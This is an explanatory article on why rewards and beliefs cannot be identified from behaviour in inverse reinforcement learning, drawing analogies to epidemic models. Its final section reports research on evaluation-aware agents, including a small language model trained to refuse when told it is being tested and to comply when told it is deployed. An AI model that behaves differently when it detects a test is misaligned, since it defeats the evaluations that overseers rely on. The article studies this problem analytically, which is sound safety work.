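The ambiguity in the rewards grows with the number of states, whereas the epidemic ambiguity is the same size for a village as for a country. A model with 300 stations leaves 300 numbers free. If each state has two actions, the data cannot determine half of the rewards' degrees of freedom.

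The theorem also implies that for every such policy, some reward explains it perfectly, so none can contradict the model. Similarly, a freely varying transmission rate can reproduce almost any death curve.

Cao and colleagues work with finitely many states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identifiability results to continuous states and actions, such as a robot's positions and joint angles. They also prove that IRL is equivalent to directly copying the expert's choices when the candidate rewards are the noise level times the logarithms of the candidate policies.

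### One policy, two rewards

Suppose that switching always works for the earlier agent with states A and B, and let γ be 0.5 and λ be 1. The agent switches from A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8.

Setting v to zero in both states gives what we can call the action reward, which is just the logarithm of the policy. Setting v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 4 gives the destination reward:

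| | Probability | Action reward, v = (0, 0) | Destination reward, v = (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Switch from A to B | 0.8 | −0.22 | −2.22 |
| Stay in B | 0.8 | −0.22 | 1.78 |
| Switch from B to A | 0.2 | −1.61 | 2.39 |

For example, the destination reward for switching from A is log 0.8 − 0.5 × 4 + 0, or −2.22.

The two rewards suggest different motives. With the action reward, the agent likes moving to B but has no interest in being there. With the destination reward, it dislikes moving but goes because B is a much better place to be. Cao and colleagues describe separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

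If the connection breaks, an agent that tries to switch from A remains in A. Both actions then lead to the same place, so only their immediate rewards matter. With the action reward, switching is still worth 1.39 more than staying, and the agent still tries to switch 80 percent of the time. With the destination reward, switching is worth 0.61 less than staying, and the agent tries to switch only about 35 percent of the time.

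These are two members of the set. In general, the odds of an attempt are $4e^{-(v(B) - v(A))/2}$, and v(B) − v(A) can be any number. The original behaviour is therefore compatible with every probability of an attempt strictly between 0 and 100 percent.

### When the noise level is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the noise level λ. The choice rule depends only on the ratio Q/λ, so multiplying λ and every reward by the same positive number leaves the policy unchanged. An observer who doesn't know λ therefore can't determine the scale of the reward either. For example, if someone takes the better train on 73 percent of mornings, the observer can't tell whether they care little about the difference and choose carefully or care a lot and choose carelessly.

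Scaling the reward and the noise together is like the trade-off between the infection fatality rate and the initially susceptible share, because both rescale several hidden quantities without changing the observations. But the epidemic scaling changes how many people have been infected, which an antibody survey can measure. The reward scaling doesn't change what the agent would do in any environment. It matters only when someone compares the reward with an outside standard, such as money. A known payoff, such as the price of a ticket, would then fix the scale.

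In practice, researchers often assume a noise level. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a standard method that learns one reward from several demonstrators of different skill and sets each demonstrator's noise level before fitting the reward. Watching agents with different noise levels in the same environment still does not help determine v, because at any given λ, two rewards that differ only in v produce the same policy.

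### Potential shaping

Machine-learning researchers knew part of this result long before 2021. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied how a programmer can add extra rewards to speed up an agent's learning without changing what it finally learns. They took any function Φ of the state, which they called a potential, and added

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step from s to s'. Along any path these additions cancel, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. What remains is −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change. The formula in Theorem 1 is the logarithm of the policy, times λ, plus potential shaping with Φ = −v.

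Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The broken connection doesn't contradict this, because their rewards depend on where the agent actually arrives, while the rewards in the table depend only on the action. The destination reward for switching from A includes a penalty of 2 for arriving in B. If the penalty applied only on arrival, an agent that failed to reach B would avoid it and would keep trying to switch 80 percent of the time. In the table the penalty applies to the attempt, so the agent incurs it even though it never reaches B.

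Behaviour before the breakdown cannot show which kind of charge is correct, because every attempt succeeded. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* defines a class of reward changes, S'-redistribution, that covers this case. These changes can move reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average, and can set the reward for an outcome that never occurs to any value. A failed switch never occurs in the original environment, so if rewards can depend on arrival, its reward could be anything.

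### The same model in economics

Economists found the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent never makes mistakes. Each option has a reward that the economist tries to infer, plus a random shock that only the agent sees. A commuter might take the slower train because a friend is on it, which looks like an error to anyone who doesn't know about the friend.

If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the exponential formula for a noisily optimal agent gives the exact probability that an option is best. The spread of the shocks plays the role of λ. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the bonus for randomness in IRL equals the average value of the shocks behind the agent's choices. Kang concludes that the two accounts cannot be told apart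 from records of states and actions. He also credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 essentially the same result for the economists' model as Cao and colleagues proved for IRL in 2021.

Economists often want to predict responses to policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust cite a study of car taxes in Denmark, where taxes had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Economists need one particular reward to make such a prediction, so they usually assume they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In a model of bus maintenance, for example, the anchor could be replacing the engine, if the economist knows what that costs the operator.

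An anchor supplies n known rewards, exactly as many as the policy leaves free. Suppose that staying pays zero in both A and B. Putting this into the formula for the reward gives an equation for each value:

$$v(A) = 0.5\,v(A) - \log 0.2, \qquad v(B) = 0.5\,v(B) - \log 0.8$$

The solutions are v(A) = 3.22 and v(B) = 0.45. The reward for switching is then 2.77 from A and −2.77 from B. If switching pays zero instead, the same method gives different values. The next table compares several assumptions, all of which fit the original policy perfectly:

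| Assumption | v(B) − v(A) | Attempts to switch from A after the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Staying pays zero in both states | −2.77 | 94% |
| All states have equal value (action reward) | 0 | 80% |
| Switching pays zero in both states | 0.92 | 72% |
| Reward depends only on the state | 2.77 | 50% |
| B is worth 4 more than A (destination reward) | 4 | 35% |

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that an anchor doesn't limit which policies the model can fit. But switching between two anchors changes the prediction from 72 to 94 percent, so anyone who uses the model for a changed environment needs evidence for the anchor.

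Newer methods use more flexible versions of the same device. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation to pick one reward from the set that fits. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovers task rewards that are the same in two environments, using a normalisation that involves a known policy and a known function of the state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to pick one of the rewards that fit. These methods make clear which reward they estimate, but the data still don't show that it is the agent's own.

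The assumption that the reward depends only on the state is stronger, because behaviour can contradict it. In the example, the behaviour in A and the behaviour in B each imply that v(B) − v(A) is 2.77. If the agent stayed in B 90 percent of the time instead of 80, the two figures would differ and no state-only reward would fit.

Adversarial IRL, a popular machine-learning method, also depends on this assumption. It trains a classifier to tell an expert's steps from an imitator's, and builds a reward from the classifier's output. Kang shows that with deterministic transitions, training that reaches the ideal solution recovers only the logarithm of the policy, which an observer could get by counting actions. Recovering the agent's reward from that requires four conditions: a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, a sufficiently connected set of states, and training that reaches the ideal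 solution.

### Watching the agent in a second environment

The broken connection also offers a way out. An observer who sees how the agent behaves after the breakdown can work out v. If the agent now tries to switch from A with probability q, then

$$v(B) - v(A) = 2\left[\log 4 - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

The difference is 0 when q is 0.8 and about 4 when q is 0.35. The reward is then determined up to a constant.

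Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues generalises this. The observer watches two agents with the same reward, or one agent twice, with different transition probabilities or discount factors. The two settings must be value-distinguishing, which means that the equations

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde{w}(s) - \tilde{\gamma} \sum_{s'} \tilde{T}(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde{w}(s')$$

for all states and actions have no solution unless w or $\tilde{w}$ is constant. The tilde marks the second setting. If a non-constant solution existed, the observer could change the value functions in both settings without changing either policy.

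The example meets the condition. For staying in A, the equation is $0.5\,w(A) = 0.5\,\tilde{w}(A)$, so $w(A) = \tilde{w}(A)$. For switching from A, it is $w(A) - 0.5\,w(B) = 0.5\,\tilde{w}(A)$, because the attempt now leaves the agent in A. The two equations together imply $w(A) = w(B)$, so $w$ is constant.

Observing two environments can also show that the assumptions are wrong, which observing only one never can. After the breakdown, an agent with the destination reward should choose to stay in B about 92 percent of the time instead of 80, because it could never return after leaving. If an observer saw 35 percent in A but still 80 percent in B, no single reward could explain both environments.

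Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a calculation. They write the equations as a matrix with one row for each state and action and two columns for each state. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix, the number of independent rows, is 2n − 1. For the example the matrix is

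$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 1 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last row is twice the third minus the first, and the other three are independent. The rank is therefore 3, as required.

A different discount factor would also be enough here. With γ = 0 the agent ignores the future, so it would switch from A 80 percent of the time under the action reward and 35 percent under the destination reward. Rolland and colleagues show that when only the discount factor changes, the reward is identifiable under exactly the condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable from one agent.

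The theorem assumes perfect knowledge of both policies, and two similar environments may satisfy it but be of little practical use. Suppose switching from A fails only 5 percent of the time. The agent would then try to switch 80 percent of the time with the action reward and 79 percent with the destination reward. An observer would need about 6,400 choices in A before that gap reached two standard errors. If switching always failed, one or two dozen choices would usually be enough. Cao and colleagues warn that the result's stability depends on how well conditioned the equations are, and Rolland and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank.

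A poorly chosen environment can also limit what other kinds of evidence reveal about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited idealised feedback in one environment leaves the reward ambiguous if the possible paths there don't differ in every feature that affects the reward. In its example, teaching in one of two environments recovers a reward that works in both, while teaching only in the other does not.

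The epidemic ambiguity is harder to remove. If the same disease reaches a second city, where the initially susceptible share is different but also unknown, applying the scaling by c to both cities leaves both death curves unchanged. A second city helps only if something else is known about it, for example that nobody there was immune.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh ask how much an experimenter could learn by designing the environments. They return to strictly optimal agents, with rewards that depend only on the state, and divide the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability comes from constant rewards and from changes of scale or origin, and no experiment can remove it. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), for example, produce the same behaviour in every environment, so Amin and Singh treat them as the same incentives in different units. Experimental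 unidentifiability remains when two rewards both fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in an environment not yet tried.

In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square on the path, y, is rewarding too. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one layout, the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how it weighs y against x.

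If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, they can find the whole reward function with a short procedure. They first run a knockout tournament, pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay in its current state or move to the partner, which reveals the better of the two. After a few rounds only the best state is left, and a similar tournament finds the worst. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the worst state is 25 percent, that state is worth 0.75 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

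The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. About 20 experiments would be enough for 100 states and a precision of one percent. Amin and Singh consider this much control unrealistic, and also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With any single maze, the best of the standard methods they tried was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

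In the two-state example with a noisy agent, the constant in the reward is representational, and so is the reward's scale if λ is unknown. The difference v(B) − v(A) is experimental, because the broken connection reveals it.

### Agents with a deadline

If an agent knows when its task will end, the last step can serve as the second environment, because its choices there reflect only immediate rewards. With the destination reward, the agent in the example would switch from A 80 percent of the time at every step except the last, where it would switch 35 percent of the time. With the action reward, it would switch 80 percent of the time at every step.

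Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when each action has only one possible outcome, the behaviour of such agents determines the total reward of every complete path from a given starting point, up to a constant. Whether it also determines the reward for each step depends on the layout of the environment. Suppose every train from station A goes to B and every train from B goes to A. We can add one to the reward for every train from A and subtract one, adjusted for discounting, from the reward for every train from B. The total rewards of all journeys of the same length from the same station then change by the same amount, so the traveller behaves as before.

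The observer can recover the individual rewards if the environment does not force the agent into such a rhythm. More precisely, if every state–action pair is reachable from every other, the lengths of all loops must have no common factor greater than one, and the deadline must be far enough away. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough to meet the condition on loop lengths. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who studies mice in a maze to let the mice stay in place.

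This result can fail when actions have random outcomes. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action sends the agent to a random state. Because the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, it chooses at random whether one state is far better than the others or all are equally good. Cao and colleagues extend the theorem to environments with random outcomes, provided that the actions differ enough in where they lead.

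The reward must also stay the same over time. If it can change from step to step, each step has its own free value function and the ambiguity returns. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from this time-varying case and narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming that the reward is sparse or low-rank. Letting the transmission rate vary freely likewise adds ambiguity to the epidemic model.

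### What no number of agents can reveal

Rolland and colleagues prove that in environments with an exogenous variable, an observer cannot recover some parts of the reward, however many agents they watch. An exogenous variable changes over time without any influence from the agent or the rest of the environment. Economic models often include exogenous variables such as the weather, customer demand or the stock market.

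Suppose a commuter hates rain and loses five units of reward on every rainy day. Rain may delay some trains and so affect which one is best, but the choice of train doesn't affect the rain. The loss is the same whichever train the commuter takes, so a commuter who didn't mind rain would make the same choices. Watching commuters in other cities, with other timetables and climates, could reveal the dislike only if they had some control over the rain they face, such as a choice of where to live.

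A modeller can remove this ambiguity by making assumptions about the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that identification becomes easier if the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features, such as travel time and ticket price. But a model with only those two features would omit the commuter's dislike of rain and still fit the commuter's choices perfectly. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits the observed behaviour of two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment, even when the observer cannot identify the true reward.

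## Proofs about agents whose decision rule is unknown or who react to tests

So far, the observer has known the agent's decision rule. Even then, the complete policy of a noisily optimal agent left one number in the reward undetermined for every state. Nobody knows the decision rule of a person or a language model, and without it, even a complete policy does not constrain the reward at all. If the agent also behaves differently when it sees signs of a test, the tester may not observe its complete policy.

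### Any reward can explain any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the decision rule, called the planner, which contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer who knows the policy π has to find the pair behind it, and a pair fits if p(R) = π.

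Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some decision rule p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the rule that returns π for every reward function. For example, a commuter who takes the direct train every morning may want to arrive on time, but the same behaviour is consistent with wanting to arrive late or spend the day at the seaside, given a suitable decision rule.

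When the decision rule is unknown, observing the agent in a second environment does not help identify the reward, although it did in the example of the broken connection. Even if the policy includes what the agent does in every environment an experimenter could build, the rule that ignores the reward can still produce that policy. Amin and Singh's series of experiments works only because they assume the agent is optimal.

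Suppose someone builds an assistant that acts on the reward it infers. The regret of the assistant's policy is the best value attainable under the true reward minus the value that the policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. The reason is that a policy's regrets under R and −R always add up to the distance between the best and worst values of R:

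$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

If values under R range from −10 to 10, a policy worth 4 has a regret of 6 under R and 14 under −R. At least one of the two regrets is always half the range or more, and the person's behaviour rules out neither reward. The bound describes the worst case, so it does not show that a bad guess is likely.

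### Why simplicity does not single out the true pair

A rule that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and the usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. They give three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy but which nobody would accept as an account of a person:

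| Decision rule | Reward | What it implies about the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Follow π whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing and acts from habit |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π chooses, 0 for any other | Wants only to do exactly what they do |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π chooses, 0 for any other | Hates what they do and always picks what they hate |

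Each of the three pairs can be written as a program for the policy plus a few extra lines. No pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy's program, because applying p to R produces the policy. The three pairs are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible length.

A further proposition shows that if (p, R) fits, so does −R paired with a rule that flips the sign of its input before applying p. The second pair's description is about as long as the first's, so simplicity does little to distinguish someone who pursues their goals fairly well from someone who pursues the opposite goals very badly.

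Armstrong and Mindermann prove both propositions for "reasonable" programming languages, in which operations such as flipping a sign or finding a maximum add at most a small constant to a program's length. They need a condition like this because someone could invent a language in which the true pair is written as a single character. But computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so the propositions are rigorous only once someone has judged which languages qualify. They also sketch a proof that similar results hold when running time counts as well as length.

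Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones, which neither proposition proves. They support the conjecture with informal arguments. One concerns anchoring, the bias by which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify every such effect. People also disagree about what is rational, and may change their minds if the questions come in a different order. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

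These arguments make it plausible that the true pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the shortest program for the policy, and human behaviour is complicated too. If brains produce behaviour by pursuing something like goals, the shortest program might already contain those goals. Favouring simple pairs would then work better than Armstrong and Mindermann expect, although a pair and its opposite would still have similar lengths.

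### What evidence could bound a decision rule

An unrestricted decision rule lets any reward fit the observed behaviour, much as a transmission rate that can vary freely over time lets almost any fatality rate fit a death curve. The epidemic model is more restrictive, because a death curve rules out fatality rates so low that the deaths would require more infections than there are susceptible people.

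Epidemiologists can also measure part of what is missing by having people record their contacts in a diary. Suppose the diaries showed that contacts in the example city had halved by the end of the epidemic, while the probability of infection per contact stayed the same. If everyone was susceptible at the start and the removal rate was 0.2, only a fatality rate of about 0.57 percent would fit the deaths.

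The closest equivalent for agents is to watch them in tasks where the observer already knows the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on twelve kinds of simulated agent in randomly generated mazes. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Half of them also made random errors. A neural network learned the decision rule, and the researchers then searched for rewards that would make the learned rule reproduce each agent's moves. They scored each method by how much of the attainable reward a planner would earn if it relied on the inferred reward:

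| What the method assumed | Average share of attainable reward |
|---|---|
| Known rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| No known rewards, but a decision rule close to optimal | 86.4% |
| A noisily optimal agent | 79.7% |
| A perfectly optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Neither known rewards nor a rule close to optimal | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the ambiguity. When the agent was optimal, the unconstrained network inferred almost worthless rewards, even though it predicted 72 percent of the agent's moves in mazes with rearranged walls, compared with 64 percent for the network that started from a near-optimal rule.

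Known rewards help only if the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks, as Shah and colleagues assume. Otherwise the agent could act on the reward in the 7,000 tasks where it is known and ignore it in the other 1,000. Learning the decision rule also reduced the reward obtained, because the neural network planned imperfectly. For optimal agents, an exact model of the rule obtained 98.1 percent of the attainable reward, compared with 86.9 percent for the network that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning an agent's biases, at least until better networks are available.

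The alternative is to assume a rule, and a wrong assumption can make an observer confident in the wrong reward. In an essay, Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a model that treats her as noisily optimal assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability. They also warn that a model with such an error may still predict well. If someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, a model that assumes they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time.

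An agent's bias can make its rewards easier to infer if the observer knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its choice reveals nothing about them. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it is.

An observer might also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who holds a full house against Bob and calls. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, and an observer cannot tell from this one decision which one she has. If Alice were a program, the observer might be able to tell from its code, since one version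 would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour.

This works only if the parts of the program represent what they seem to represent. An AI system's developers can inspect its internal computations far more easily than a neuroscientist can inspect a brain, but they still need evidence about what those computations represent. Epidemiologists start with a better idea of what their parameters mean, because they can define and count contacts and days of illness.

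### When beliefs and desires trade off

A choice also depends on what the agent believes. In Clifton's ultimatum game, the responder's choices depend only on the sum of F, a dislike of unfairness, and I, a belief about what a tough reputation will earn. Suppose a proposer is 90 percent confident that (F, I) is (0.05, 0.15), where reputation is the main motive, and assigns the other 10 percent to (0.15, 0.05). The proposer will still be exactly 90 percent confident after a million games, because both pairs have the same sum and so predict the same choices.

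Both players now learn that the next game will be the last. A responder with F = 0.15 will accept any offer above 0.15, and one with F = 0.05 any offer above 0.05. The proposer is 90 percent confident that F = 0.05, so an offer just above 0.05 has an expected payoff of about 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. An offer just above 0.15 would be accepted in either case and yield about 0.85. The proposer therefore makes the lower offer, and gets nothing if fairness was the main motive (F = 0.15). At 89 percent confidence, the higher offer would have had the better expected payoff.

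#### Predicting choices when the desires are known

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much uncertainty about an agent's beliefs remains once its desires are known. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer's data record this utility, and that the agent has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the setting where it is observed. The agent's beliefs form a causal model, which specifies what would happen if someone intervened to change part of the world.

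Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of recovery. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a particular level. Two causal models agree with all the existing data but disagree about these patients:

| | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 40% | 60% |
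| With the second drug, according to model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to model 2 | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. The data cannot show which model the AI has, because only 40 percent of the patients already had the relevant blood pressure. Among those patients, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The AI could believe anything about how the other 60 percent would respond at that blood pressure, so it could expect treatment 1 to help between 40 and 100 percent of all patients, and treatment 0 to help between 20 and 80 percent.

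An observer can rule out a treatment when its highest possible success rate is below the other treatment's lowest possible rate. In their main theorem, Bellot and colleagues give the general form of this condition and prove that no weaker one is enough. In the example, if more than two-thirds of the patients had already had the relevant blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the observer could be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. Watching the AI in more settings narrows the ranges of possible success rates. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, not how, the observer cannot use past behaviour to rule out any choice.

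An observer can learn even less from behaviour about some of the AI's other beliefs. Whatever the AI does, it could believe that changing a patient's sex or race would make no difference to the outcome, so an observer can never conclude that it intends to be unfair. An observer can narrow down, but not settle, what the AI believes about harm. In the example, it could believe that giving everyone treatment 1 harms anywhere from 0 to 40 percent of patients, those who would have recovered with treatment 0.

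Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs are only approximately correct, the ranges widen. If it pursues something other than the recorded utility, an observer can still set limits on what it might choose in the new setting, provided they know how closely the two are related. Without that knowledge, the observer cannot narrow down the AI's possible choices, much as an observer cannot narrow down the possible rewards in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

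#### Recovering beliefs when the goals are known

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a more optimistic result by letting the observer set the agent's goals. The observer can then infer how the environment behaves from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We could let the robot choose between two goals, having the door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes or having it open more than 30 times. A competent robot will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. We can estimate the probability that the door opens by changing the number 30 until the robot switches goals.

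The theorem applies to any agent that is competent at goals with up to n successive steps. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer's estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When the probability is 0.5 and the agent is at least 90 percent as successful as the best agent, the error is at most 0.11 with 51 steps and 0.05 with 201. In this sense, an agent that can pursue long and varied goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate goals may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

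They also tested the method in a small simulated environment with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite and unchanging, that the agent can see all of it, and that every state is reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can see only in part.

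Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with planning and IRL. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, IRL derives a goal from a policy and an environment, and their method derives an environment from a policy and a goal, so each requires two of the three. Their proof shows only that the policy contains information about the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan.

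### Agents that recognise a test

Developers usually judge a language model by how it behaves in tests, and they want to know how it will behave afterwards. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as an identifiability problem. A hypothesis θ about the agent's goals or constraints is verifiable under a test procedure E if no other hypothesis gives the same probability distribution over everything the tester could record. This is structural identifiability, with test records in place of a death curve.

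An agent is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a signal z that is statistically related to whether a test is under way. The signal could be a style of formatting or a standard opening instruction, and the agent does not have to understand what the signal means. Santos-Grueiro cites experiments in which language models changed their behaviour in response to such signals.

The central theorem has three assumptions:

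1. The tester sees only a finite set of possible interactions.
2. The agent's policy can depend on z.
3. Two different hypotheses exist whose policies agree throughout the test but differ elsewhere.

It concludes that no test of this kind can distinguish the two hypotheses. For the proof, Santos-Grueiro writes out the probability of a test record h, in which the tester's messages are $o_1, o_2, \ldots$ and the agent's responses are $a_1, a_2, \ldots$:

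$$P_\theta(h) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_i q(o_i)\,\pi_\theta(a_i)\right]$$

Here $q(o_i)$ is the probability that the tester sends the i-th message, given the record so far, and $\pi_\theta(a_i)$ is the probability of the agent's response, given that record, the message and z. The formula averages over the values z can take during the test. Only the policy $\pi_\theta$ depends on the hypothesis, and by assumption the two policies are equal throughout the test, so every possible record has the same probability under both hypotheses.

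The third assumption is nearly the conclusion itself, and the proof would also work for an agent that ignored z. The theorem adds little to the familiar fact that finite tests don't settle what happens in untested cases. Evaluation awareness matters because it stops random sampling from finding those cases. If a model misbehaves in one percent of ordinary conversations and acts the same way in tests, 300 randomly chosen conversations have a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. If it misbehaves only when it sees no sign of a test, even three million tests that carry the sign will not include a failure.

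Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid without falling into lava. Guardrails always line the bridge in the test, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always takes the safe path, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48 percent.

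#### How far behaviour can differ

A more informative result limits the difference between behaviour in tests and in deployment. The agent can respond to the test only through what it observes, so its actions cannot contain more information about whether a test is under way than its observations do. If tests and deployment are equally common, it follows that

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z; \mathbf{R})}$$

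V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any set of actions. $I(Z; \mathbf{R})$ is the mutual information between the agent's observations Z and the setting **R** (test or deployment), which measures how much the agent can learn about the setting from its observations. If the agent sees a single cue that indicates the correct setting 55 percent of the time, the probability of any given behaviour can differ between test and deployment by at most 10 percentage points. The limit rises to 86 points if the cue is right 90 percent of the time, and there is no limit if the cue is always right.

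Unlike the theorem, this bound suggests a way for testers to improve their guarantees, which is to make tests look more like deployment. It is less useful for rare disasters. To guarantee that the probability of a catastrophic action rises by no more than one in a thousand, a tester would have to reduce the mutual information to half a millionth of a nat (the unit used with natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 nats for a perfect cue.

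#### A language model trained to switch

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave differently in tests. An opening instruction described the setting as either a test or deployment. The model learned to answer the same user requests with a refusal label after the test instruction and a compliance label after the deployment instruction. On new requests with the same two instructions, it gave the correct label every time. A tester who used only the test instruction could not have distinguished it from a model that always refuses.

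The switch depended heavily on the wording. Santos-Grueiro rephrased the instructions and tried 1,440 cases that indicated a test and 1,440 that indicated deployment. The model gave the correct label in only 459 of the 2,880 cases (15.9 percent), of which 458 were test cases and one was a deployment case. About two-thirds of its answers contained neither label, and all but one of the answers that did contain a label were refusals.

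Santos-Grueiro reads the drop as further evidence that test results reveal little about a model's underlying policy. The pattern also shows that the model had learned to react to particular phrases rather than to recognise tests in general. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model with misleading test results, which is all Santos-Grueiro claims for it. It does not show how often this happens when nobody trains for it.

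#### People who react to a death count

People, unlike the virus, change their behaviour when they hear about deaths, and their reaction can look almost exactly like growing immunity. In the constant-rate model, the factor $e^{-bC}$ slows the growth of deaths because susceptible people are running out. Suppose instead that hardly anyone is immune, but that people reduce transmission by the same factor as the reported toll, C, rises. In the example city, they would cut transmission by 39 percent for every thousand deaths.

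A disease that kills 10 percent of the people it infects could produce nearly the same death curve while infecting fewer than 5 percent of the city. A modeller who assumed constant transmission and no prior immunity would again estimate a fatality rate of about 0.5 percent.

The recorded deaths are still real and come from the epidemic that the modeller wants to explain. A test-aware model's record describes its behaviour in tests, but the question is how it behaves elsewhere. The epidemic case is most similar when officials stop publishing death counts, because people might then relax and transmission could rise in a way that the earlier counts gave no reason to expect.

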